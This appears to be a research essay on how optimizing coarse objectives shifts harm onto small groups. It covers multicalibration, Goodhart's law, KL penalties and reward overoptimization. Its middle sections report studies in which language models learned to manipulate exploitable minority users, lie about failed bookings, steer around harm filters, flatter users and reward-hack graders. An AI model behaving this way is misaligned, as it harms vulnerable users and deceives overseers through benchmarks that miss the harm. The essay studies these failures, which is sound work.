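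On most of the tabular datasets, the correction did not significantly improve simple neural networks. The exception was a set of mortgage records, where the worst group's error fell by 0.03 to 0.07. Ordinary training, with no information about which groups mattered, had already done about as well as the specialized algorithms could.

The networks still did not do well in every group. On a dataset of medical expenses, their calibration error was 0.024 overall and 0.086 in the worst group, and the better of the two algorithms reduced the worst-group error only to 0.076. Some of the difference between the overall and worst-group errors is probably noise. The study allowed groups as small as 0.5 percent of the data, or about 50 people in this dataset, and chance alone can produce errors of several hundredths in a group that size.

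Large vision and language models had more room for improvement. Correction reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases, from 0.07 to 0.02 in one model that examined tissue images for cancer. But a correction does not always need information about the groups. *Isotonic regression*, for example, adjusts everyone's predictions with the same rising curve. Its results were very different for two of the text models.

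| Model and task | Calibration error | No correction | Isotonic regression | Best multicalibration algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | Overall | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| | Worst group | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | Overall | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| | Worst group | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

For the toxic comments, fixing the overall error also fixed much of the error in the worst group, as one would expect if the two errors had the same cause. For the product reviews, isotonic regression made the model almost perfectly calibrated overall but left most of the worst group's error in place.

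### Accuracy that pays and equality that costs

Kearns and colleagues searched a very large family of subgroups for the worst one, while Hansen and colleagues looked at a short list. That alone would make the Kearns results look worse. More fundamentally, the two studies measured different properties, which relate differently to the training objective.

Correcting the predicted probabilities for a small group lowers the model's average squared error. Suppose a model predicts 30 percent for a group in which the true rate is 50 percent. Changing the prediction to 50 percent lowers the squared error by (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04 per member. If the group is 5 percent of the population, the average error falls by 0.002. A training program that minimizes squared error will make this change without any instruction to protect the group, provided the model can represent the change and the error is detectable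 in the data.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, describe an exact version of this link. A predictor has low multicalibration error with respect to a class of models if and only if its squared error cannot be reduced by replacing its predictions with those of a model from that class, separately at each level of prediction. They also report a related theorem that a neural network with the lowest possible loss is multicalibrated for every group that some smaller network can identify. The theorem does not establish how much smaller that network must be, so it cannot guarantee protection for any particular group.

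But if the most accurate classifier has different false positive rates or acceptance rates for two groups, equalizing those rates means making more mistakes, and training will favor the method that adds the fewest. Suppose a lender has 400 applicants, made up of 100 green men, 100 blue men, 100 green women and 100 blue women. It would approve 60 applicants in each group of men and 40 in each group of women. The lender is less sure about green applicants, so reversing a decision adds an average of 0.1 mistakes for a green applicant and 0.3 for a blue one.

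| Approvals per 100 | Blue men | Green men | Blue women | Green women | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Equal rates by color and by sex | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 4 |
| Equal rates in all four groups | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 8 |

Under the large-group limits, the optimal solution approves 20 more green women and 20 fewer green men. Men and women now have equal approval rates, as do blue and green people, but blue women have gained nothing. Harm has relocated from green women to green men, which is a mild form of the toy pattern. The highest α × β among the four groups is 0.025 both before and after, so a score for the worst group would not reflect the green men's loss. Scores also fell on the real datasets, but some subgroups there may have become worse off while the worst one improved.

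Whether large-group limits protect the smaller groups depends on which decisions can be reversed with the fewest added mistakes. If reversing a decision added 0.1 mistakes for any woman and 0.3 for any man, the way to meet the large-group limits with the fewest added mistakes would be to approve 60 in all four groups, which would make the small groups equal without limits of their own. That could be why large-group limits worked on Law School and fell short on Adult, although Kearns and colleagues did not measure which reversals added the fewest mistakes, and neither study was designed to test this explanation.

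Some of their evidence does fit it. At the start of training on Communities and Crime, the classifier wrongly flagged mostly white communities as violent more often than others. By the seventh round of correction, it wrongly flagged mostly Black communities more often, and by the thirteenth the pattern had reversed again. The swings shrank as the program added constraints on more subgroups.

The large vision and language models look like an exception, because correction improved them even though their objective already rewarded accurate probabilities. The likely reason is that the objective rewarded accuracy only on the training examples, where the models had little error left to correct. Hansen and colleagues note that neural networks usually fit their training data this closely, even when they make errors on new cases.

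### Multicalibration in industry

If accuracy in small groups serves the objective, correcting a model for small groups should also improve it overall. Hansen and colleagues found that the correction sometimes lowered overall accuracy instead, by about two percentage points on the mortgage records. Their algorithms needed data that the original model could have learned from, so the loss may come from holding back that data rather than from a conflict between accuracy in small groups and accuracy overall.

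*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in use at Meta that supports that reading. Engineers name features such as age and country instead of listing groups, and the method fits a series of decision trees that search those features for regions where the model's predictions are wrong. Each round takes the previous round's predictions as an extra input. The process stops when the overall error on held-out data stops falling.

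On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error across a very large collection of groups by an average of 56 percent, compared with about 10 percent for isotonic regression. MCGrad also made the models more accurate. Tax and colleagues present these results as contradicting earlier findings that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration may reduce accuracy.

The two findings contradict each other less than they seem to. Tax and colleagues started from logistic regression, a simple model that leaves more error to correct than a neural network does. Their measure also reflects the strength of the statistical evidence for an error, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the error. The largest reduction, 93 percent, came on a dataset of 3.2 million records. On the medical expenses data, with about 11,000 records, the reduction was under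 3 percent, about what Hansen and colleagues would have predicted.

In *Clustered Calibration*, Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025) also found more room for improvement in tabular data. They grouped cases by how a trained model represents them internally and fitted a separate correction to each cluster. On six tabular datasets, this matched or beat corrections that treat all cases alike, and the gains were more consistent than on images or text. However, the clusters reflect distinctions the model has already learned, so they may not match the groups the public cares about.

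Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. In live tests it beat a standard correction on 24 of 27 models. On a second platform it reduced overall prediction error for about 89 percent of 120 models. These results measure overall performance, so they do not show how much any small group gained.

The method also keeps correcting only while the overall error falls, so it helps a small group only as far as doing so improves the total. In the squared-error example, a group with a 0.05 percent share would contribute 0.00002 to the average, which is easily lost in noise. Tax and colleagues found that engineers would not accept a method that made overall performance worse, and that many struggled to say which groups needed protection. A correction that protected a minority but made the average visibly worse would probably not have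 reached production.

A pollution cap conflicts with the freight planner's objective, just as the requirement to equalize approvals conflicts with the lender's. The world model is in a better position because its training rewards accurate predictions. If it learns from readings in every neighborhood, it may predict neighborhood pollution well even if the specification limits only the city average. Its modelers could then add a limit for each neighborhood without building a new model, although its predictions would be least reliable where there are the fewest readings.

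## Language models that learned to harm a small minority of users

A chatbot can tell people apart by what they write, so it can treat one user in fifty differently even if nobody has defined a group for that user. To test whether training could produce this behavior, Williams, Carroll and colleagues rewarded language models for pleasing simulated users, a few of whom liked harmful advice (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The models learned to give harmful advice to those few and sound advice to everyone else.

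### Training on user ratings

Developers have traditionally paid people to judge a model's replies. Ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up, are free and show whether customers like the product. Williams and colleagues studied what happens when a developer trains a model directly on these ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and trained it in a loop.

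1. The model talks to a batch of simulated users.
2. Another language model plays the users and scores the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers label the best-scoring sixteenth of the conversations "thumbs up" and the worst-scoring sixteenth "thumbs down", and set the rest aside.
4. They adjust the model so that it writes more like the first group and less like the second.

In a batch of 160 conversations, ten get a thumbs up and ten get a thumbs down. The adjusted model then has a new batch of conversations, and the loop repeats until the scores stop rising. If a manipulative reply appears by chance and scores well, the next version of the model will write more replies like it, even though the training includes no instruction to manipulate anyone.

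| Setting | What the user wants | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Help with a problem such as gambling or drug use | Encouragement to carry on | To encourage the problem |
| Booking | A flight, hotel, table or event ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Action advice | Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | Going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
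| Political questions | The chatbot's opinion | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user rewarded harm in this way. Safety training kept most of the model's early replies harmless, but within a few rounds the model behaved harmfully. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing.

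### When only 2 percent of users reward harm

Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users harder to exploit. These users preferred sound advice, and only 2 percent of users still rewarded encouragement. The model could see notes about each user's background and character, which implied that the exploitable users were gullible or depended too heavily on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

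When only 2% of users are exploitable, encouraging harmful behavior in everyone is a poor strategy. If encouragement raises an exploitable user's score by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3, encouraging everyone changes the average score by 0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3 = −2.88 points, while encouraging only the exploitable users raises it by 0.06 without lowering anyone's score. Although that gain is tiny, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in the exploitable users and treat the rest properly. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect would fade at even smaller shares of exploitable users.

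They also gave a model trained with 10 percent exploitable users two sets of notes about the same man. He had been off methamphetamine for three days and asked whether a small dose would get him through his shifts at work. The model told him to take it when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, but suggested other ways to cope when they described him as willing to examine his addiction's effect on his family. When asked to write out its reasoning first, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

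### Why broad tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran three standard tests on the trained models. Two measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. One tested whether a model changed its quiz answers when the user suggested an answer, and the other whether it praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. The third measured how often the model completed a sentence with toxic language. Scores often hardly changed, even for models trained entirely on exploitable users. The scores of the model trained with 2 percent exploitable users did not differ from the starting model's.

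Averaging explains only part of this. If a model harmed every exploitable user and nobody else, 2 percent of all its therapy conversations would be harmful, which a careful tester could detect. But the standard tests contained no gullible user with a gambling problem, so their averages included none of the harmful conversations.

The learned habits spread beyond the conversations that produced them. For example, a model trained on action advice also lied about bookings. The tests did not cover the situations in which the habits appeared. Another language model could recognize the harm in therapy and political conversations, but it often missed the subtler steering in the other two settings. Outsiders would struggle to run this kind of check because it requires conversations like those used in training.

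The subgroup limits from the fairness research weight harm by group size, so they could also miss a minority this small. A group with a 2 percent share can never score above 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196.

### Safety data and filters

One attempted remedy was to mix examples of safe and unsafe replies into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that the remedy was working.

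The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case. In the therapy and political settings, the conversations that passed the filter were mostly harmless, yet the model being trained still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones.

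In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter's input included the failed booking, and its instructions described hiding an error as deception, but it still let many of these conversations through.

This is the clearest case of relocated harm in the experiment. The ratings still rewarded silence about the error, and training shifted toward a tactic that the filter let through. The total harm may have fallen, because someone whom a chatbot talks out of a trip probably loses less than someone who arrives at the airport without a ticket. But the person who skips the trip may never learn that there was a problem, which the traveler without a ticket will discover at the airport.

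### What the experiment supports

The argument for relocation assumes that many plans pass the check and that they differ in hidden harm. The results support both assumptions, because the starting and trained models had the same benchmark scores but treated exploitable users very differently. The argument also assumes that the search is strong enough to find the plans that score best. The evidence for this is fairly good, since even a crude method that explored by random sampling found a strategy directly opposed to the model's safety training.

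The experiment cannot show that real users reward harmful replies, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. They concede that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They argue that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real users would reward such replies, which is plausible but requires evidence from real users.

The benchmarks also differed from a safety specification because Williams and colleagues applied them only after training. The model never had to satisfy them, so they could not have caused the harm to shift. Training followed a badly chosen objective, and the only constraint was the filter, which was another fallible language model rather than a proof.

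The notes may also have made the exploitable users too easy to find. Williams and colleagues checked this by changing what distinguished the two kinds of user.

| Difference between the two kinds of user | What the model did |
|---|---|
| No notes, but a fairly revealing first message | Learned to target faster than with the original notes |
| No notes, and a first message with only faint clues | Struggled after one message, succeeded after two |
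| No difference until the conversation develops | Harmful in 75 percent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 percent with others |
| Notes that differ only in favorite color | Learned to target faster than with the original notes |

The most troubling result for specification writers is that the model learned to harm people who liked red, a group an auditor would be unlikely to list.

However, half of the users in these checks were exploitable, which makes weak clues far more useful. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much with an exploitable user as it loses with anyone else. It then produces a net gain on average whenever the user is more likely than not to be exploitable. If half of all users are exploitable, any clue pointing that way is enough. If only 2 percent are, the clue must be more than 49 times as common among exploitable users as among other users. A written note about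 gullibility could be that strong a clue, but one ambiguous message probably would not be. The checks therefore show that the model did not need the notes when half of users were exploitable, but they do not show that it could find a 2 percent minority without them.

Williams and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. Harmful behavior rose in these models too, with less tuning of the training process. This shows that the harm was not limited to one small model. But they reported this result for the four basic settings, so it leaves open whether larger models target small minorities as precisely.

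### Tests on other models and real users

A follow-up found that larger models are not consistently safer or more dangerous. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of the therapy, advice and political settings. Half of the users were exploitable. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited these users less; the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. Larger models exploited them more in the other two settings, where the correlations were +0.81 and +0.72.

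The therapy result shows how the relocation argument can fail. Larger models earned high ratings with safe replies, perhaps by using a warmer tone or giving more personal advice, so harm was not the only way to please exploitable users. This corresponds to a freight plan that is both cheaper and harmless.

The training method probably helped too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a model could learn only from behavior it already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues had picked the extremes from a much larger pool, where a single rare and harmful reply could be selected. Most safety benchmarks again failed to predict which models would exploit users, although sycophancy scores did predict this in the advice setting. All 11 models were several generations old by 2026, and the study did not test minorities as small as 2 percent.

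*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 newer models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini-3.6-Flash, in the role of a company's customer assistant. Each model had a hidden instruction to promote an option it would not have recommended on its own. In one case, a customer short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the instruction, the model recommended the refund every time. With it, the model cited the customer's money troubles as a reason to take the voucher.

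To measure targeting, Jiang and colleagues compared messages from customers who were distressed or worried about money with matched messages in which the customer was calm or had plenty of money. Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money worries to push the hidden goal. Money worries raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points among the nine open models and by 21.6 points for Gemini-3.6-Flash. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever followed the hidden instruction, and GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers with money worries less than customers without them.

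The objective came from a written instruction, so no training rewarded this harm. The study shows that most of these models will use a person's weakness when it serves their goal, but it does not show that ordinary training gives them such a goal. Programs trained to detect the exploitation missed more of it when the customer was vulnerable, possibly because sympathetic and exploitative replies use many of the same words. These detectors also did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training data.

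*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on reactions from real users. Meta predicted which replies would receive a heart, or "Love", and rewarded the model for writing them. Only about 0.1 percent of messages received one, so a small and unrepresentative set of reactions shaped the replies everybody saw. In a live trial, the most heavily trained version received 28 percent more hearts, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

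Broad checks did detect a decline this time in both helpfulness and safety. The model also began saying goodbye too early, exploiting the fact that people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent. Han and colleagues did not test whether the model treated vulnerable users differently. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which also describes training chatbots in production, reports that predictions of users' approval were too easy to game to serve as a direct reward, and that its developers used them only as an additional score when ranking replies.

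### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and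 the company decided to trust the users.

The trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured approval, which was also part of the training signal for the update. A good result was likely whether the model had become more useful or just more flattering.

In this case, training probably did select for the harm, and aggregate tests missed it. But OpenAI described a change in the model's general behavior, not different treatment of a minority. So the tests lacked a measure of flattery, and separate approval figures for each group of users might not have revealed it. The most vulnerable users may have suffered most from the flattery, even though the model did not single them out.

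### Rare distress in real conversations

The vulnerable groups that companies have since measured are much smaller than 2 percent of users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change considerably as its methods improve. The Decoder calculated that the percentages amount to about 560,000 people a week in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

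Harm to groups this small can disappear from an average even if no optimizer hides it. In a trial with 100,000 users, about 70 would show signs of psychosis or mania. If approval among those 70 fell from 100 percent to zero, the overall approval rate would drop by only 0.07 points. A one-point rise among everyone else would increase the overall rate by about 14 times that amount.

Tests built around these users gave very different results. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, an earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted only 27 percent of the time, and an updated version did so 92 percent of the time. OpenAI had chosen hard cases, so the first figure is not the model's success rate in everyday use. It also doesn't show that training had rewarded the bad replies, since a model can handle a rare situation badly because its developers never taught it to do better.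 These users also may not be exploitable in Williams and colleagues' sense, because a person in distress may well dislike a harmful reply.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to judge whether real users reward harm. The study analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as a chatbot confirming someone's delusion of persecution. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

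In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This is the best evidence so far for the assumption that Williams and colleagues had to build in, but it is indirect because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a safer reply. Approval was below average when users had visibly acted against their own values or judgment, often because they regretted doing so, but above average when they had come to believe something false.

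Sharma and colleagues examined whether one of Anthropic's own reward models, trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, would select for this behavior. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite it, generated 32 replies to each and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing from more replies did not change the rate of harmful ones much, whereas raw approval might well have pushed a model toward harm.

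By May 2026, ChatGPT could carry short notes about serious warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the notes improved safe responses in difficult suicide and self-harm cases by 39 percent. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes, so a developer who chose updates by average approval would have had no reason to adopt this one.

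## Does hidden harm grow as the search gets stronger?

The freight planner has so far chosen between two or three plans. A real planner might compare millions, and the wider search could find more plans like B or more plans like the harmless night deliveries. Which kind the planner chooses depends largely on how much the savings from hidden harm vary from plan to plan.

### Picking the best of n plans

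Suppose every plan passes the pollution check and the planner picks the one that saves the most money. Part of each plan's saving comes from true merit, such as better-packed trucks, and the rest comes from hidden harm, such as sending every truck down one short corridor. Suppose also that these two parts, measured relative to the average plan, vary independently and each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Because both parts have the same distribution, hidden harm accounts on average for half of the winning plan's extra saving, whether the planner compares ten plans or ten billion.

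The advantage grows slowly. The largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5 for n = 100 and 4.9 for n = 1,000,000. The total saving is the sum of two independent parts, which multiplies the spread by √2, so the winner's total saving averages about 3.5 for n = 100 and 6.9 for n = 1,000,000. The last three columns of the table show the saving minus the harm, for different amounts of harm per unit saved through hidden harm.

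| Plans compared | Saving from merit | Saving from hidden harm | Net benefit, 1 unit of harm | Net benefit, 2 units | Net benefit, 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 | −3.4 |

Searching ten thousand times as many plans roughly doubles both the hidden harm and the merit of the winning plan. In this model, a stronger search therefore increases a plan's net benefit or net harm but doesn't change one into the other. Merit and savings from hidden harm contribute equally to the winner's advantage because they vary equally across plans. If the savings varied only a third as much as merit, they would supply a tenth of the advantage.

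### Heavy tails

The result changes if a few plans save enormous amounts through hidden harm. A distribution has a *heavy* tail if the probability of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows, and a *light* tail otherwise. In the standard normal distribution, which has a light tail, a value above 4 is about 700 times rarer than a value above 2. In a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, which has a heavy tail, the probability of exceeding x is 1/x² for any x above 1, so doubling any threshold above 1 makes values beyond it only four times rarer.

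The largest of n draws from this Pareto distribution grows roughly as √n, reaching around 10 for 100 plans and 1,000 for a million. If merit is still normally distributed, the plan with the most merit in a million has an advantage of only 4.9. The planner therefore picks whichever plan gains most from hidden harm, and that plan's merit is about average.

A freight plan's cost can't fall below zero, so the savings from hidden harm are limited. But a plan that saves only a modest amount can still do enormous damage.

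### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) start with a regulator who permits every state where some metric reaches a threshold, a rule similar to a coarse specification. They distinguish four ways the metric can stop tracking the regulator's goal.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Freight example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors | The cheapest plan owes part of its low cost to hidden harm |
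| Extremal | Selection leads to conditions where the usual relationship breaks down | A low average normally means clean neighborhoods, but not under plan B |
| Causal | Somebody changes the measure without changing what it stood for | Filters remove soot but not the noise that used to rise and fall with it |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the measure | A trucking firm underreports its mileage |

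Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional failure as unavoidable with any inexact measure. Under a cap, though, it affects cost more than pollution, because the planner has no reason to minimize pollution. Extremal failure is the main danger for a coarse constraint. Plan B is an example, but it is extreme only in its concentration, which the world model does not track, so an alarm for unusual averages would not detect it.

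Causal failure can happen whenever the planner can alter the checked quantity in a way the modelers didn't consider. Adversarial failure needs another party with its own aims, as in the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which supposedly led people to breed cobras for the payment.

### What the tail theorems prove

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study a measure M that equals the true goal G plus an error. They keep only the options with the highest M and work out how G changes as the selection becomes stricter. In most of their results, the error is independent of G.

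If the goal G and the error are both normally distributed, G keeps rising as selection gets stricter, although M slowly becomes less informative among the top options. If G lies between 0 and 1 and the error has a heavy tail, stricter selection first raises G and then lowers it, eventually to the level of an option picked at random.

The distribution of errors makes a large difference even when M and G have a correlation of 0.99 across all options. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation, M with normal errors remains useful until the selection is stricter than about two options in 100 billion. With heavy-tailed errors, trouble can start once the selection is stricter than the top 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would then require a correlation of 0.99995. A high correlation across ordinary plans is therefore poor evidence about the plans a strong search will choose.

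El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender system whose designers underestimate how quickly users become attached to what they have already seen. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, estimated and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest estimated satisfaction achieved less than 2 percent of the best actual satisfaction. They present this as an illustration rather than evidence about real recommenders.

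Independence is a poor assumption for hidden harm, which raises a plan's score and lowers its true value at the same time. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and distinguish three outcomes:

- *benign*, where the measure stops being informative but the goal still reaches its maximum;
- *weak*, where the goal stalls below its maximum;
- *strong*, where the goal falls to its minimum.

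For normal variables, they show that options scoring above a high threshold m have an average goal of about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. They state the result for a greater than b, which guarantees a benign outcome.

The freight calculation meets that condition only if residents lose less from the hidden harm than the planner saves through it. If they lose k units for each unit saved, the formula reduces to m × (2 − k)/2, which is negative when k exceeds 2. The goal can then fall without limit even though every tail is light. The amount of harm per unit saved is therefore as important as the tails, and it is easier to estimate.

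When errors depend on the goal, an error distribution with a lighter tail can do more damage than one with a heavier tail. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the worst options tend to have the largest errors. A lighter tail makes huge errors rarer, so an option has to be even worse to produce one. The average goal value shrinks as 1/m² with one heavy tail and as 1/m³ with a lighter one.

### Staying close to ordinary behavior

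Developers often try to limit such errors by penalizing a language model for departing from its base policy, the way it behaved before this stage of training. They usually measure the departure with *KL divergence*, which averages, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the new policy makes its own actions than the base policy did.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this safeguard can fail completely when the error has a heavy tail. Suppose the base policy's scores follow the Pareto distribution above, with an average of 2 and a one-in-a-million chance of a score above 1,000. A new policy that produces such scores one time in a thousand doubles the average to about 4, but its divergence is only about 0.006. A policy that produces scores above a million one time in a million also averages about 4, with a divergence of about 0.00001. The average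 can be made arbitrarily high while the divergence is kept arbitrarily small. If the extreme scores come from errors, the new policy is no more useful than the old one.

A freight planner could follow the dispatchers' usual routes on 999 days and do something drastic on the thousandth. That day would barely count toward a limit on the planner's average departure from normal practice.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit if the error has a light tail and is independent of the true value. A light tail alone doesn't ensure this. In one of their counterexamples, the scorer is exact for exceptional options and noisy for ordinary ones. Very high scores then come mostly from overrated ordinary options, so the average true value of the selected options falls back to zero.

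### Knowing when to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how often more optimization does harm, using small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, where both the proxy reward and the true reward can be calculated. As optimization increased, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments, so the effect was common but far from universal.

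They explain the fall geometrically. All achievable behaviors form a shape with flat sides. An optimizer moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it hits a side, then moves along that side. This still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

For example, let x be how fully a planner loads its trucks and y how much it concentrates traffic. The planner maximizes savings of x + y, while the city's true benefit is x − 0.2y. x can reach 1, when the trucks are full, and y can reach 5. From (0, 0), the planner raises x and y equally until it reaches (1, 1), where the true benefit is 0.8. The trucks are then full, so it raises only y until it reaches (1, 5). This triples savings from 2 to 6 but reduces the true benefit from 0.8 to 0.

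Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that needs an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The optimizer should stop when the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below the sine of that bound times the length of the proxy vector. In the example, the angle is about 56 degrees, and using it as the bound gives a threshold of 1.18. The gain is 1.41 along the diagonal and 1 along the limit, so the planner stops at (1, 1), which is the correct point. With a mistaken bound of 40 degrees, the threshold drops to 0.91, so the planner continues along the limit and loses all the true reward it had gained.

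Being cautious also means giving up some gains. If savings really were the city's only concern, a planner that used the 56-degree bound would forgo two thirds of them. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but reduced the reward by 10 to 44 percent on average, depending on the environment.

### Is harmful optimization the default?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw on the tail theorems to call for a principled limit on optimization, for instance by stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity. They argue that no objective fully captures what developers want and no training process fully achieves its objective, so some gap between what developers want and what they get is inevitable. In general-purpose AI, that gap can widen along any of the many dimensions the objective omits. They therefore consider strong Goodhart failure a plausible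 default and expect it to end in loss of control. They want a limit because nobody can tell in advance how much optimization would cause this failure.

The argument that a gap is inevitable is convincing, but it doesn't show that hidden harm grows as the search gets stronger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every option still ranks them all correctly. The argument from many omitted dimensions is also inconclusive. Many small independent errors add up to roughly a normal distribution, but a single heavy-tailed error among them gives the total a heavy tail. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover specific distributions and that the real tails are unknowable. If so, nobody can call the bad case the default or rule it out.

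Their claim about the breaking point is stronger, but it depends on whether anyone can measure the true goal. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the true reward has at most one peak as a model chooses among more samples, and developers can calculate where it lies from a one-time sample of true rewards. Developers have no true rewards to sample for harm in an unmodeled sub-state, so they would have to guess the limit, and the freight example shows that a guess can be far too high or far too low. The argument for a limit is therefore strongest where harm is hardest to observe, but nobody can tell there whether the limit is tight enough.

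### Training past the peak

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized language models against a learned reward model and tracked their score on a separate "gold" model that stood in for human judgment. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell. The fall was less steep when the reward model was larger or had more training data. They warned against extrapolating these results to models that can deliberately manipulate the reward, which theirs could not.

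In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with a more recent method. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters to answer medical and scientific questions, using a cheap language model to grade each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model from another company graded the trained models' answers to a separate set of questions.

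On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and fell to about 28 percent by step 600, while the weaker judge's score kept rising, to 72 percent. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. If one judge were consistently too strict or too generous, that would shift its curve up or down but would not make the two diverge. The stronger judge is itself a language model and could be wrong, but the answers had also become more formulaic, which is consistent with the models having learned shortcuts.

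The fall did not grow steadily with model size. Scores on the science questions fell by 16 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 22 for the 4-billion model and 17 for the largest, measured from the peak to the average over steps 400 to 600. These models are small by 2026 standards, so the results don't establish what happens in frontier models.

Some training runs do harm almost from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model that learned to add citations and legal jargon. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points while its proxy reward rose. On a smaller test set, accuracy had already dropped from 50 to 33 percent between steps 15 and 45 of the 476-step run.

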